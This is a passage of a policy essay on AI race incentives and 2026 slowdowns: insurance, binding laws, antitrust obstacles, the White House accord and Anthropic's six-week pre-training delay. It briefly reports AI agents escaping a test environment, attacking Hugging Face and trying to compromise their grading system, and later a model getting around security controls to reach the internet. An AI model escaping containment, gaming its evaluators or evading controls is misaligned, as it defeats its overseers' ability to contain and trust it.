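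Compulsory insurance could make a company pay for the risk in advance. Cover for the full $50 trillion would cost about $1 trillion if the premium equalled the expected damage, which would make the release unprofitable. But $50 trillion is about half of what the world produces in a year, and no insurer could pay it. Smaller policies would be more practical, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer's work. These policies would be most useful for small companies that could cause more damage than they could pay for.

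A law that binds every competitor does the most to change a company's incentives. In the example of the six-month wait, waiting saves the company $10 billion, but it loses $50 billion if it waits alone and only $5 billion if its rivals have to wait as well. It would therefore want to wait under such a law. The law has to be hard to evade, and thezvi doubts that a rule requiring risk reports would constrain a developer that wanted to game it. Governments may also become less willing to pass such laws if the public loses its economic leverage.

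### The slowdown of September 2026

Events in 2026 gave a first indication of how developers behave when the danger becomes visible. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped in July from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other development.

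In September, OpenAI head Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing down, so it is hard to separate safety motives from commercial ones.

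The next day, 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

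1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others can check what they do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

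Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and gained access to the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. The simplest version of the race argument, that no developer ever slows down alone, is therefore wrong. But OpenAI stopped after its own systems had misbehaved in public, when continuing would also have hurt the company, so its pause is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause before any accident.

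### Why agreeing is difficult

A LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explained why a developer might refuse to stop alone. Suppose a developer thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. By its own estimate, stopping and letting another developer lead would raise the risk by 20 percentage points. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can apply it to itself, and they can't all be right that they are the safest.

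Now suppose that the chance of success would be 90 percent if everyone slowed down. A developer that cares mainly about the outcome would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. A developer that cares mainly about winning would rush ahead as soon as the others slowed. An agreement can work with the first kind if everyone can check compliance, but with the second kind it needs penalties. The difficulty OpenAI describes is about trust, because a laboratory that slows down on its own initiative can't tell whether others are doing the same.

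Evaluators may lack the access or independence to check developers' precautions properly. thezvi writes that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy. Evaluators could still build trust between rivals by reporting on each developer's precautions but not its capabilities, since knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

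Competition law is another obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to produce less as harmful to customers, and an agreement to slow down can look the same. Holland & Knight warns that American law gives such agreements only partial protection. On 21 September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

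AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the current and former officials who responded were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Official guidance from 2014 allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

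The officials have a point, because a slowdown could suit the leading companies for reasons unrelated to safety. According to UA.News, Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors would more easily see a path to profit if the race slowed. Jensen Huang, whose chip company Nvidia would lose orders, opposes a slowdown. A law avoids part of the problem, because legislators and courts can change it and the companies can't use it to fix prices. It can still favour large companies that can afford to comply. But the motives behind a proposal don't show whether it would reduce the risk, and a cartel would be unlikely to choose a rule that lets a regulator block the largest developers' training runs.

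The White House accord of 29 September doesn't address these questions, and its commitments are modest. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, set up an internal team to check their work, accept an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It doesn't limit the pace of development. In the race model, such a pledge changes nothing, since a company that ignores it loses only some reputation.

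### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) before starting. That makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause.

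Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and a lead of months allows a delay of about that length. Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. If safety research halved the risk every year, the fastest rate in the earlier table of Bostrom's waiting times, six weeks would lower a 20 percent risk to 18.5 percent. Anthropic may make faster progress than that because it is moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and related work.

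Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and make up part of the lost time. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and by 16 percent in all, according to UA.News. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. But a stockbroker also recommended the shares that day, and they joined a widely followed stock index, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewards caution.

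Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model in this way. The race argument predicts this difference, because a company will accept a longer wait if its competitors must wait too. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first step, so it may lengthen it without a law.

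Under the rest of his proposal, all frontier developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model that was too dangerous, and a regulator would set capability thresholds that developers could cross only with matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone, which the race model also assumes.

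Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei's proposed measures for slowing AI development are far too weak. He compares AI development to driving towards a canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. If superintelligence were six model generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI.

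Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the limit as safety methods improve. It wants common standards so that a careful developer doesn't lose out to a faster one. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word, and it promised to publish its own scores. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code. An agreement without checks or penalties would be easy to break.

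Neither plan binds developers in other countries. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a law imposed a 90-day wait on each of four model generations and Chinese developers didn't wait, the delays would add up to about a year and use up even a 12-month lead. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports. Amodei wants those controls too, along with talks on safety. A few short waits wouldn't need China's agreement, but a slowdown of one or two years probably would.
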